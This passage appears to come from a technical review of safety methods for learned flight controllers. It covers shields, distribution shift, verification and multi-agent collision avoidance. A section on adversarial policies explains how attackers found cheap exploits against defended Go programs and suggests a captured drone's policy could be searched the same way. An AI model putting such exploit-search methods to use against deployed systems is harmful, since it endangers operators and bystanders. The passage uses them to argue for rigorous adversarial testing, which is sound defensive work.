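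Feng and colleagues reduce this drawback by letting the shield learn about the train as it operates. The shield starts with cautious bounds on how the train responds to its brakes. If those bounds guarantee braking at only 0.6 metres per second squared, a train travelling at 20 metres per second has to allow 333 metres to stop. If measurements later raise the guaranteed rate to 0.85, it needs only 235 metres. The guarantee is probabilistic and relies on assumptions about the form of the brakes' response and the size of the measurement errors.

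Wrong sensor readings can defeat a filter even if its model is perfect. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and stored terrain data, so a position error or a new mast missing from the map could lead it to predict a clear path. If the policy and the filter share a sensor, one fault can give both wrong data, so a separate source of position or height is valuable. Sometimes the filter lacks the information it needs. AFRL has a system that also prevents mid-air collisions, but according to Wetsig, the lack of a suitable data link for exchanging aircraft positions delayed its introduction.

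Constraints can also conflict. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses roughly 180 metres of height while pulling out at 4 g, but only about 110 metres at 6 g. If it is 150 metres above the altitude floor, it has to either drop below the floor or exceed a 4 g limit. A filter that accounts for both limits from the start will begin the recovery earlier, but a gust or another aircraft can still leave no command that satisfies every rule. The designer therefore has to rank the rules in advance. Leaving a geofence is usually better than hitting another aircraft, but if the fence marks a hostile border, a commander may need to make that choice instead of an engineer.

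The backup manoeuvre itself can cause harm. Circling is a safe default in empty airspace but may not be over a battlefield, and an automatic landing may endanger people on the ground. Pilots can also have legitimate reasons to accept more risk, so Hobbs and colleagues say designers have to consider adjustable risk levels and an off switch.

Finally, a filter that works with position and speed cannot detect some harms. It can keep an aircraft inside its safe set for an entire flight, but it cannot check whether an attack the aircraft contributes to follows the legal rules of distinction and proportionality. It also cannot check whether a decision aid has given a commander misleading advice.

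## Checking the policy in conditions it was not trained for

Engineers first measure a policy's reward and cost in the simulator it was trained in. In service, a drone's payload changes, its propellers wear, and the wind and light vary. A policy generalises if it still performs well under such changes. For a safety-critical system, engineers have to check reward and cost separately, because a change can worsen one without worsening the other.

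### Keeping the reward and losing the safety

J_C(π, E) denotes the expected cost of policy π in conditions E, and d denotes the budget. The policy is trained to satisfy J_C(π, E) ≤ d only in the training conditions. The safety constraint generalises to a wider set of conditions if the same inequality holds for every E in that set.

Suppose the drone in the wood gets a heavier battery. It may reach the clearing as quickly as before but turn more widely, passing trunks at 10 centimetres instead of 50. Its reward is unchanged, but it has lost most of its safety margin. In fog, the drone may hover because its depth image is blurred, until it has to land, which is safe but useless. A test that records only how often the drone arrives would miss the smaller safety margin.

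A short lemma in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates the loss of safety to the size of the change:

P(unsafe) ≤ α + Lδ

Here α is the violation probability in the original conditions, δ is the size of the change, and L is the most that the violation probability can rise per unit of change. If α is 1 per cent and each extra metre per second of wind adds at most 2 percentage points, then the violation probability with 3 metres per second of extra wind is at most 7 per cent. The lemma assumes that the vehicle's behaviour and the cost vary smoothly with the conditions. Engineers rarely know L, and near a threshold, such as the wind speed at which the motors reach maximum thrust, it can be so large that the bound is useless.

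### What can change

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts shifts by the part of the decision process that changes: the starting state, the dynamics, the reward or the observations. It illustrates each with a small grid. In the dynamics example, previously stationary obstacles start to move one cell per step. In the observation example, the agent's view is displaced by one cell in each direction. For an aircraft, grouping shifts by cause is more practical.

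| What changes | Example | Effect on a finished policy |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Heavier payload, worn propeller | The same command produces a different movement |
| Weather | Gusts, fog | Wind changes the movement, and fog changes the readings |
| Sensors | Misaligned camera, delayed images | The policy reacts to a scene that is displaced or out of date |
| Tasks and limits | A higher altitude floor | The policy keeps to the old limit |
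| Opponents | Deliberate obstruction or jamming | Conditions change in whatever way harms the policy most |

Changed limits are easy to overlook because a trained policy receives no reward or penalty in flight. If an airspace authority raises the minimum altitude from 100 metres to 150, a policy that learned to cruise at 110 will keep cruising there unless its designers made the minimum altitude an input and varied it in training. Updating the limit in a safety filter may require changing only one number.

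### Perfect in training, unsafe in new grids

In an early study, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) found that even a very mild shift can cause serious failures. They trained agents on a limited number of five-by-five grids, each with one goal cell and one lava cell. Agents gained a point for reaching the goal and lost one for entering the lava. The team then tested them on new grids from the same random generator, with the same rules. Agents that had performed perfectly in training still entered the lava in new grids, and agents trained with a standard algorithm did so even after training on 1,000 grids. Earlier work cited in the paper had achieved perfect generalisation on similar grids after training on 10,000.

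Two modifications significantly reduced catastrophes. The first, an ensemble, averaged the estimates of nine networks that started from different random parameters. In one example, an agent using a single network would have moved into the lava, but the average favoured a safe move. The second, a "blocker", was a separate network trained to predict whether an action would lead straight to a catastrophe. If it rejected the agent's preferred action, the agent tried its next choice. But with more than 100 training grids, the agent with a blocker reached the goal less often than the unmodified agent, probably because the blocker also rejected safe moves.

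The benefit of ensembles mostly disappeared in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels and combined them by vote or by averaging. The combined agents fell into the lava about as often as a single agent, with a slight improvement only at 10 levels. They suspect the results differ because the fatal move in the grid comes one step before the lava, whereas in CoinRun the agent is already in the air by then and cannot turn back. A blocker that recognises only the last step before a disaster has the same weakness. Aircraft are closer to CoinRun, since when a drone is flying too fast, the error comes well before the collision.

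### Eight safe training methods on new patients

More recently, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well policies trained with safety constraints stay within them when conditions change. They used simulated diabetes care, where a policy recommends insulin doses and meals. Patients differ in how they respond to insulin, and the policy cannot observe those differences directly. They trained policies with eight methods, including CPO and Lagrangian training. They trained each policy on one simulated patient, then tested it on nine others of the same age group and diabetes type.

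The targets were to keep blood glucose in the healthy range more than 80 per cent of the time and a clinical risk index below 5. Seven of the eight methods met both targets on average on the training patient, but all seven missed both on the new patients. With CPO, time in range fell from 87 to 77 per cent and the risk index rose from 4.1 to 5.7. With Lagrangian proximal policy optimisation, time in range fell from 85 to 75 per cent and the index rose from 4.1 to 6.2. The eighth method never learned the task, so it was not very safe even on the training patient.

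These figures do not predict losses in flight, because training on a single patient is a severe test and glucose changes far more slowly than a drone's position. However, they show that policies trained with a whole family of methods can satisfy a constraint in training and violate it in other conditions, so a better algorithm is unlikely to solve the problem. The closest equivalent for aircraft is a policy trained on a model of one airframe and then installed across a fleet.

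### RL-STPA: from a list of losses to an operating envelope

Engineers deciding where a policy may fly need a procedure for choosing which changes in conditions to test. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control instead of chains of broken components. The US Army funded the work under a contract on assuring machine learning in armaments, and two of the six authors work for its development command. The paper's example is a simulated quadrotor delivering a package in a forest.

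Engineers first identify the losses to prevent, such as injury to a person or destruction of the drone, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is coming too close to an obstacle, and the corresponding constraint is a minimum separation of 0.25 metres. In a conventional system, engineers would then diagram the control software. A neural network has no modules to diagram, so RL-STPA divides the mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, then descent and landing. The policy still trains on the whole mission, but engineers test each phase separately.

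For each phase, the engineers list unsafe actions. For obstacle avoidance, these are failing to avoid an obstacle, swerving when nothing is there, and reacting too late or too weakly. The engineers then disturb the simulation and look for conditions that trigger these actions. The suggested disturbances include sensor noise, a partly blocked view, slow motors, wind and fog. The number of tests grows quickly when disturbances are combined. Five levels each of wind, sensor noise and delay give 125 combinations, or 2,500 flights at 20 per combination.

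Senczyszyn and colleagues report results for obstacle avoidance in increasing wind:

| Wind (m/s) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The still-air baseline had 20 runs, too few to establish a low failure rate. With three trees close together instead of one, success fell to 90 per cent even without wind. The team traced most failures to the drone reacting too weakly, although in wind it sometimes reacted too strongly.

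The next step is to trace each failure to a safety requirement and set the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the drone may fly. The team concluded that the policy was safe to deploy among obstacles of constant size in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, but their results do not support this. Even in still air, the drone came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree in runs that counted as successes because it reached the target. The proposed envelope therefore covers conditions in which the drone usually reaches the target, even though the policy broke the separation constraint in some of them. An assessor should ask for the share of runs that met the constraint at each wind speed, which the team did not report.

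The last step is to retrain and repeat the analysis. Senczyszyn and colleagues added training stages of 3 million steps at each wind level and a penalty for passing too close to obstacles. They do not report the results, so the study shows that the procedure can find weaknesses but not that retraining removes them. They also acknowledge that the method can miss rare failures and relies on an accurate simulator. Even so, RL-STPA gives an assessor a valuable written link between each loss, the tests for it and the limits on use.

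### Training on many conditions or on the worst

Domain randomisation is the most common remedy for the gap between simulation and reality. Before each simulated flight, the software draws new values for quantities such as mass, drag, wind and sensor delay. A policy that performs well across these variations is more likely to work in the real world, because real conditions may resemble one more variation.

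Randomising a simulator's parameters can make a policy too cautious. Suppose braking varies between 4 and 6 metres per second squared, and the policy cannot determine which value applies. To be safe at 10 metres per second, it has to allow 12.5 metres to stop, although a drone with the best brakes needs only 8.3. A policy with a memory of recent commands and movements can infer how strong its brakes are and adjust its stopping distance. Someone also has to choose the ranges, and wider ones need more training. Randomisation cannot add an effect that the simulator lacks, such as turbulence behind a tree trunk.

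Kwon and colleagues point out that studies of domain randomisation have mainly measured reward, so there is less evidence about its effect on safety constraints. As in the simulated air missions, a policy can meet a limit on average and still fail often in one kind of condition. Suppose a short route through the wood is safe in ordinary weather, but the drone hits a branch on 20 per cent of flights in strong wind. If 5 per cent of simulated flights have strong wind, the average collision rate is 1 per cent, so a policy limited to an average of 1 per cent may take the short route even on windy days.

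Robust training removes this loophole by imposing the limit in the worst conditions:

maximise the lowest J(π, E) over all E in the set

subject to J_C(π, E) ≤ d for every E in the set

Engineers can approximate the worst case by training a second policy to disturb the first, for example by choosing when gusts arrive. In the example above, robust training rejects the short route because 20 per cent exceeds the budget. If the drone cannot sense the wind, it then has to take the long route on calm days too. Training gives the policy no protection against a condition left out of the chosen set, but if the set includes an absurdly severe condition, the safest policy may be to stay on the ground.

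### Adapting to new conditions in use

A controller can also adjust to the conditions it meets. Adaptive control, an older branch of engineering, estimates quantities such as mass or drag during operation and corrects the commands accordingly. Engineers have used it on quadrotors with uncertain parameters, but traditional versions need to know the form of the vehicle's equations in advance. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, combine adaptive control with a policy that learns by copying demonstrations. Small errors in such a policy can carry the vehicle into states that the demonstrator never visited. The training method addresses this shift, while the adaptive controller deals with uncertainty in the vehicle and its surroundings. The paper demonstrates the combination on a drone that had to avoid unsafe regions.

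Another option is to leave the policy fixed and adapt the model inside the safety filter. Kwon and colleagues added a shield that forecasts each patient's glucose, using recent measurements to combine several learned patterns of response. The shield makes actions with a dangerous forecast much less likely. Among new patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, it raised the time in range from about 79 to 93 per cent for Lagrangian proximal policy optimisation, and from about 82 to 95 per cent for CPO. Among those without a pump, it raised the Lagrangian policy's time in range by only 4 percentage points, and patients' glucose varied more.

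A simpler shield with fixed rules often made glucose control worse. It corrected high glucose with too much insulin, then corrected the resulting low with food, which caused large swings. A flight filter with the wrong model could cause a similar cycle of overcorrection. The adaptive shield barely helped the policy that had never learned the task, because it chose among actions the policy already favoured.

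The adaptive shield has a probabilistic guarantee that extends easily to aircraft. Suppose a filter's altitude forecast is too high by more than 5 metres at most 1 per cent of the time. If the filter rejects every command with a forecast below 105 metres, any command it passes will keep the aircraft above 100 metres over the forecast period with a probability of at least 99 per cent. But the error rate must stay at or below 1 per cent in the new conditions, and a shift may raise it. Adaptation also takes time, and the aircraft flies on an outdated estimate until enough data arrive.

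### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

If a drone cannot handle a situation, it may still be able to detect that something is wrong and switch to a backup manoeuvre or call for help. One method is to compare several independently trained networks. They tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones. Kenton and colleagues tested this in CoinRun with the score

U = αμ + βσ

where μ is the average return that the five networks predict, σ is the spread of their predictions, and α and β are adjustable weights. The agent asks for help when the score crosses a threshold. After training on 10 levels, including the spread made the agent better at predicting a fall into the lava one step ahead. The spread was less useful for predictions ten steps ahead and for agents that had trained on more levels.

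That timing is a problem for flight because, at a hundred decisions a second, one step lasts a hundredth of a second, which leaves no time to brake. At that rate, a detector that raises a false alarm on one decision in a thousand will also interrupt the drone about every ten seconds. Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces the interruptions but delays the response further. Networks trained on the same data can also all make the same mistake, in which case their agreement is falsely reassuring.

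The fallback also has to work in the unfamiliar conditions. Hovering is a reasonable response to a strange camera image if the drone has another source of position, but not if the image is the first sign that its position estimate has failed. Simple checks on known limits, such as measured wind, vibration and the difference between commanded and actual acceleration, can supplement a learned detector. These checks are easier to test than the detector, but they catch only problems that someone anticipated.

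### Learning after approval

If a policy continues learning in service, each update produces a new policy, and earlier tests are only indirect evidence about it. For example, a drone that learns to fly with a worn motor could also change how it avoids trees, even if nobody intended that.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) examines whether simulated robots stay safe as they keep learning. In one test, a running robot lost and regained legs while its speed limit stayed the same. In another, a robotic arm moved through a series of household tasks and had to avoid tipping a coffee mug. Violations rose at the start of new tasks, although the safety rule had not changed. With CPO, they rose again when the arm returned to a task it had already practised.

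This is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill as its parameters change to fit a new one. A common countermeasure, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most in earlier tasks. Coursey and colleagues combined EWC with a penalty for unsafe events and called the result Safe EWC. The table shows averages over five training runs. "Forgetting" is the loss of reward on returning to a task, relative to the reward gained by learning it.

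| Method | Cost, running robot | Forgetting, running robot | Cost, arm | Success rate, arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimisation, no constraint | 7,368 | 0.24 | 112,210 | 89% |
| The same with EWC | 6,423 | 0.24 | 130,253 | 88% |
| CPO | 496 | 0.59 | 68,818 | 85% |
| PID Lagrangian | 577 | 0.24 | 18,057 | 1% |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 0.18 | 25,014 | 14% |

Safe EWC avoided the jumps in violations that CPO showed, but mostly failed at the arm's tasks. EWC without the safety penalty had about as many violations as unconstrained training, so remembering earlier tasks was not enough to make the policy safe. Protecting mainly the parameters associated with low cost did not reliably prevent violations either. The arm's costs varied greatly between runs and tasks, so small differences in them mean little. Real conditions would also be harder in one respect, because the learner in these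 experiments was told when each task changed.

With present methods, it is safer to freeze the approved policy. The aircraft can record data in service, and engineers can retrain the policy on the ground and test the new version again before release. This takes time, and the frozen policy may suit the aircraft less as parts wear. Learning a filter's model in flight is easier to justify if a proof covers every value the model can take. Even if the filter's proof still holds after retraining, engineers have to measure again how well the system performs its task and how often the filter intervenes.

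### Opponents who adapt

An opponent, unlike the weather, can search for a policy's weaknesses and choose conditions that expose them. Even good average performance over random conditions therefore reveals little about how the policy will perform against an opponent. The clearest evidence comes from Go, where programs have played far better than humans for years.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, and KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until it was too late to save it. Human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer, and it also worked on other leading programs.

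The attacker trained by playing many games against a frozen copy of KataGo, without needing access to its parameters. It learned only from its own moves and consulted KataGo's network to predict the replies. A hostile group with a captured drone or a copy of its software might be able to run a similar search in a simulator.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had already added positions from the ring attack to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, to see whether the weakness came from the network's design. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The project's website, *Adversarial policies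 in Go*, adds a result for KataGo at its highest search setting. In the table, "search" is roughly the number of continuations the program examines before each move. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64.

| Defended program | New attack | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
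| KataGo, December 2023 | Sacrificed stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. KataGo's extra training stopped the original attacker completely, and more search often reduced the losses. But each defence worked much better against known attacks than against new ones, and new attacks often took little computing to develop. The one with sacrificed stones took 6 per cent of the computing used to train its target, and the separately trained ring attack took less than 5 per cent. To a human player, the ring attacks look like small variations on one idea that is easy to counter. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play,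 in which a program trains only against copies of itself, leaves such gaps, which would be a concern for any aircraft policy trained in the same way.

Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, also beat KataGo in July 2026, winning two of three games with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report citing the Yonhap agency. He won the deciding game through cautious, conventional play, so the match is better evidence of KataGo's ordinary strength than of hidden weaknesses. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that the former champion Ke Jie said on a livestream in August that deliberately clumsy moves can defeat the best programs, even if the program gets a nine-stone head start. His remark fits the earlier research but is not a controlled test.

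The problem occurs in the fighting game Street Fighter as well as in Go. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers froze a trained Street Fighter policy, trained an opponent to beat it, and used the opponent's success rate to measure how exploitable the policy was. Policies trained against other learners were mostly harder to exploit than those trained alone, but researchers using existing methods still struggled to produce one without exploitable weaknesses.

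Physical limits give an aircraft some protection that a Go program lacks. A filter that assumes another aircraft will make the worst possible movement does not need to predict the pilot's intentions, provided that the assumed limits on speed and turning are correct and the sensors work. It offers less protection against an opponent who falsifies the sensor readings. An opponent might also trigger the filter repeatedly, so that the drone stays safe but never completes its task. Engineers should therefore test a policy against opponents by training new attackers against the final version, filter included, because success against a fixed list of old attacks is much weaker evidence. They should also report how much computing the attackers used.

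## Keeping safety as systems grow

The safety filter on the X-62A protected a single aircraft, used a model with eight state variables, and was tested for only minutes at a time. A system in regular service may need a more detailed model, a larger network, dozens of vehicles, and flights of several hours. Each kind of growth weakens safety guarantees for a different reason, so a method that works for a larger network may not work for a larger fleet.

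### More state variables

Reachability analysis finds the largest possible safe set by working backwards from failure. The exact version stores a value for every point on a grid covering all the states. With 100 points per variable, each extra variable multiplies the total number of points by 100.

| Model | Variables | Cells | Memory at 4 bytes per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet with wings level: height, pitch, load factor | 3 | 10⁶ | 4 megabytes |
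| Position and velocity in three dimensions | 6 | 10¹² | 4 terabytes |
| Jet as modelled for the X-62A tests | 8 | 10¹⁶ | 40,000 terabytes |
| Quadrotor, including its rotation | 12 | 10²⁴ | 4 trillion terabytes |

A computer that updates a billion cells a second would need almost four months for one pass through the eight-variable grid, and the calculation takes many passes. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) describes grid methods as accurate but limited to systems with relatively few variables. A coarser grid only partly solves the problem. With 20 points per variable, the grid would have a manageable 26 billion cells, but its altitude points would be about 210 feet apart across the 4,000-foot band of the X-62A's altitude test.

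Engineers therefore start by leaving variables out. Singletary and colleagues treated the jet as a single point, set its angle of attack to zero, and ignored wind and changes in airspeed. For wings-level flight, they needed only three variables. These assumptions have to hold in flight, and one such simplification caused the small load-factor overshoots in their tests.

A neural network can also replace the grid. In DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin published in 2021, the network represents the safety value V of each state x at time t. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) gives the form as

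V(x, t) = ℓ(x) + (T − t) N(x, t)

where ℓ(x) is the present safety margin, T is the end of the period considered and N is the network's output. At time T the second term vanishes, so V is exactly right there. Training then works backwards from T. The software picks random states and times, measures how far V is from satisfying the reachability equation, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. The memory required depends on the size of the network, so extra variables cost much less. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report accurate results on test problems with up to 80 dimensions. They also applied their method to small racing cars whose observations contain more than 16,000 numbers.

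Neural methods give up the guarantee. *ConDR* (2026) points out that they recover the exact answer only as the error shrinks to zero over the whole range of states, and sampling cannot establish that. Suppose an engineer checks a million random states and finds no mistake. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the network could still be wrong on 3 states in every million, which is 30 billion cells of the eight-variable grid. A policy that flies close to its limits may well visit them. *ConDR* trains the network to mark too many states as unsafe rather than too few. This is a sensible aim, but the training does not prove that the network is cautious everywhere.

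An implicit safe set, the kind that the X-62A's filter used, avoids the grid without giving up the proof. The filter does not store the set but tests each state by simulating the backup manoeuvre. Singletary and colleagues define the margin of a state x as

h_I(x) = the smaller of (1) the lowest value of h during the next T seconds of the manoeuvre and (2) the value of h_b at its end

Here h is the distance to the operating limits, and h_b is non-negative in a small region where the backup controller can keep the aircraft indefinitely. The state is safe if h_I is at least zero. A ten-second simulation at 100 steps a second requires 8,000 updates for eight variables, and doubling the number of variables roughly doubles the number of updates. The guarantee holds for any number of variables if the model is correct and the final region is safe.

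Relying on one manoeuvre shrinks the safe set, but the smaller set has been acceptable in practice. The same method stopped a quadrotor travelling at more than 100 kilometres per hour before it crossed a vertical geofence. An implicit safe set is probably the better choice where a good backup manoeuvre exists. Neural reachability is more useful when the right escape manoeuvre depends on the situation, but its result then needs a separate proof.

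### Larger networks

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a region. Testing cannot do this, because even five inputs with 100 possible values each have ten billion combinations.

Suppose a very small network steers a drone along a corridor. Its input x, between −1 and 1, is the drone's offset from the centre line, and its output is the strength of the steering correction:

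y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Each term is one neuron, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. It never exceeds 1, but the verifier still has to prove that the requirement holds.

The simplest method bounds each neuron separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the method can only show that their sum lies between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. This bound is loose because the two neurons can never both be positive. A better method bounds each neuron above by a straight line in x. Over this range, max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the lines, x cancels and the bound is exactly 1. Splitting the region at x = 0 also works, because one neuron is zero on each half and even the simplest method then gives a bound of 1.

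The leading tools for verifying neural networks combine linear bounds with splitting the problem into cases, and they run on graphics processors. Each neuron whose output could be either positive or zero may double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds usually let the tools settle most cases early, but the tools still run out of time on some problems.

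An annual competition measures what these tools can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists networks with about a hundred to 138 million parameters. The largest classifies photographs, and the properties to be verified range from those that allow one pixel to change to those that allow slight changes to all 150,528. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, since a proof about one pixel covers only a tiny region of possible inputs.

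Most of the control networks were far smaller. One well-known set, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 networks, each with 5 inputs and 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed about two minutes for each proof. Another set covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. A controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images had about 203,000 parameters, but the benchmark replaced the camera with a second network that generates runway images from four numbers. A proof about this combination covers only the images that the second network can generate.

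*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. Settling a problem means either proving that a property holds or finding an input that breaks it, and the tool found such an input in 1,182 cases. The runner-up settled 3,108 problems. Two researchers had built it in two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

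Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. The year before, Kaulen and colleagues had found that, because of rounding, the same input could break a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. An assessor should therefore ask for confirmation from a second tool, and for evidence that the proof holds for the arithmetic of the aircraft's own computer. In the longer term, the organisers want to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

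Even a correct proof about a network may not show that the vehicle it controls is safe. Suppose a verifier proves that a network never advises a left turn when another aircraft is close on the left. The aircraft may still collide if the turn to the right comes too late or the next advice reverses it. A proof about the vehicle has to account for its speed, turning ability and delays, and for how each command changes the network's next input.

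Following the loop step by step widens the bounds. If each step widens them by 2 per cent, they are 7 times as wide after 100 steps and 20,000 times as wide after 500. At a hundred decisions a second, 500 steps is five seconds of flight. By then, the bounds probably include a collision even if none is possible.

A safety certificate avoids this growth. It is a function, similar to a control barrier function, that marks certain states as safe. The verifier proves that no forbidden state is marked and that the policy always takes the vehicle from one marked state to another. Checking a single step is then enough to cover a flight of any length. In the nine control tasks, the network being verified includes the vehicle's dynamics, the limits and the policy, and the proof has to cover every state in a bounded region. This is the right kind of proof for a vehicle, but the tasks have at most six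 variables. In another control benchmark, whose network has 275 parameters, the vehicle is itself a small network trained to imitate a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. The proof applies to the imitation, so someone still has to bound how much it differs from the real machine.

### More vehicles

The number of pairs of aircraft that must stay apart grows from 6 with four aircraft to 4,950 with 100. Ten aircraft that each choose among five actions have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, joint choices at every step. Four copies of the eight-variable model have 32 variables, and the exact grid would need 10⁶⁴ cells.

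Checking each pair of aircraft separately takes much less computation but can miss dangers that involve three. Suppose one drone flies between two others that are closing in from the left and the right. Each pair looks safe because the drone could escape the left one by moving right and the right one by moving left, but it cannot do both. According to Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, specialists call such a state a "leaky corner", and nobody knows how to find these states without repeating the analysis for all the aircraft together. Existing collision avoidance systems for airliners assume that a conflict involves no more than two aircraft, and rely on earlier traffic planning to make this true. Dense drone or air-taxi traffic would break that assumption.

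Choi and colleagues deal with the problem in layers. A learned policy is trained to keep each vehicle out of situations where constraints might conflict. If several vehicles come close anyway, the software picks the pair that most urgently needs correction, and a filter keeps that pair apart. They introduced the filter gradually during training, because a strict filter from the start would have limited exploration. In simulated air-taxi traffic and in flights with small Crazyflie drones, the layers significantly reduced conflicts with little loss of efficiency, though the strict guarantee still covers only pairs of vehicles.

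Constrained multi-agent learning gives every vehicle a policy that uses only its own observations. The vehicles share a reward for the task, and each has its own safety constraints. Kushwaha and colleagues call this a young research area with many open problems. One of the stronger recent results comes from Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*. Their method learns a function B that predicts the worst safety reading a vehicle will have during the rest of the flight, with negative values for safe flights. The policy then has to satisfy

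B(next state) ≤ 0.7 × B(current state)

so the predicted margin can shrink by at most 30 per cent in one step. Where the policy meets this condition, training improves its performance on the task. Elsewhere, training reduces the violation.

Zhang, So and colleagues tested the new method on teams of three vehicles in seven simulated tasks, and on teams of five and seven in one of them. With the same settings throughout, close to 100 per cent of the vehicles stayed safe, and the teams did the task about as well as teams trained to ignore safety. The Lagrangian alternative did much worse. Its published version changed the multiplier with a step size of 10⁻⁷, so small that the multiplier was in effect a fixed penalty. With a step size large enough to matter, task performance worsened sharply and safety violations spiked during training. The new method's guarantee requires the condition to hold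 in every state, which the researchers say is hard to achieve with learning.

Larger teams need a rule that does not depend on their size. A graph-based barrier function represents vehicles as points in a network, each linked to the neighbours within its sensing range. Every vehicle applies the same learned function to its own neighbourhood. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines the team as safe exactly when every neighbourhood is safe, so no central computer has to check every pair of vehicles. The function must give almost no weight to vehicles at the edge of the sensing range, or its value would jump whenever a neighbour appeared.

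*GCBF+* (2024) trained such a function on 8 simulated vehicles in about three hours and tested it with up to 1,024. Filters that solved one problem for the whole team needed more computing power than was available for teams of more than 32. When all 1,024 vehicles were packed into the same area, more than 80 per cent avoided every collision, but up to 200 could have collided. In a larger area with 128 obstacles, more than 98 per cent arrived safely, so crowding seems to matter more than the number of vehicles.

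Even when a high percentage of vehicles stay safe, a large team can still have regular crashes. In simulations with an earlier version of the method, *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) reports that every drone stayed safe in teams of 16 and 99.3 per cent did in teams of 128. In the larger teams, that is nearly one crashed drone per run on average.

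The real flights in *GCBF+* took place indoors with at most eight Crazyflie drones, far fewer than the thousand vehicles in simulation. The drones swapped places across a circle. Six drones did this 32 times without a collision, which is consistent at the 95 per cent confidence level with a collision rate of up to about 9 per cent. A laptop did the computing, and an external system supplied the drones' positions.

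### When two safe policies are unsafe together

Suppose two drones are approaching each other and need a combined deceleration of 6 metres per second squared to avoid colliding. One manufacturer's drones split this equally, so each supplies 3. Another manufacturer's drones follow a right-of-way rule under which one supplies all 6 and the other does not slow down. Each type is safe when it meets its own type. But if a drone of the first type meets one of the second that has the right of way, the first supplies 3, the second supplies nothing, and they may collide.

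Researchers treat safety in larger systems as a problem of dividing up the work. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) defines a vehicle's responsibility as how far it will depart from its intended command to satisfy the shared constraint. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) avoids duplicated effort by making one vehicle in each pair enforce the separation. Its proof that no vehicles collide assumes that a vehicle never underestimates how strongly its neighbour is accelerating towards it. In *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025), the vehicles divide the duties through local auctions, so no central computer has to assign them. These methods work only if every vehicle follows the same scheme, and the auctions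 also require working radio links.

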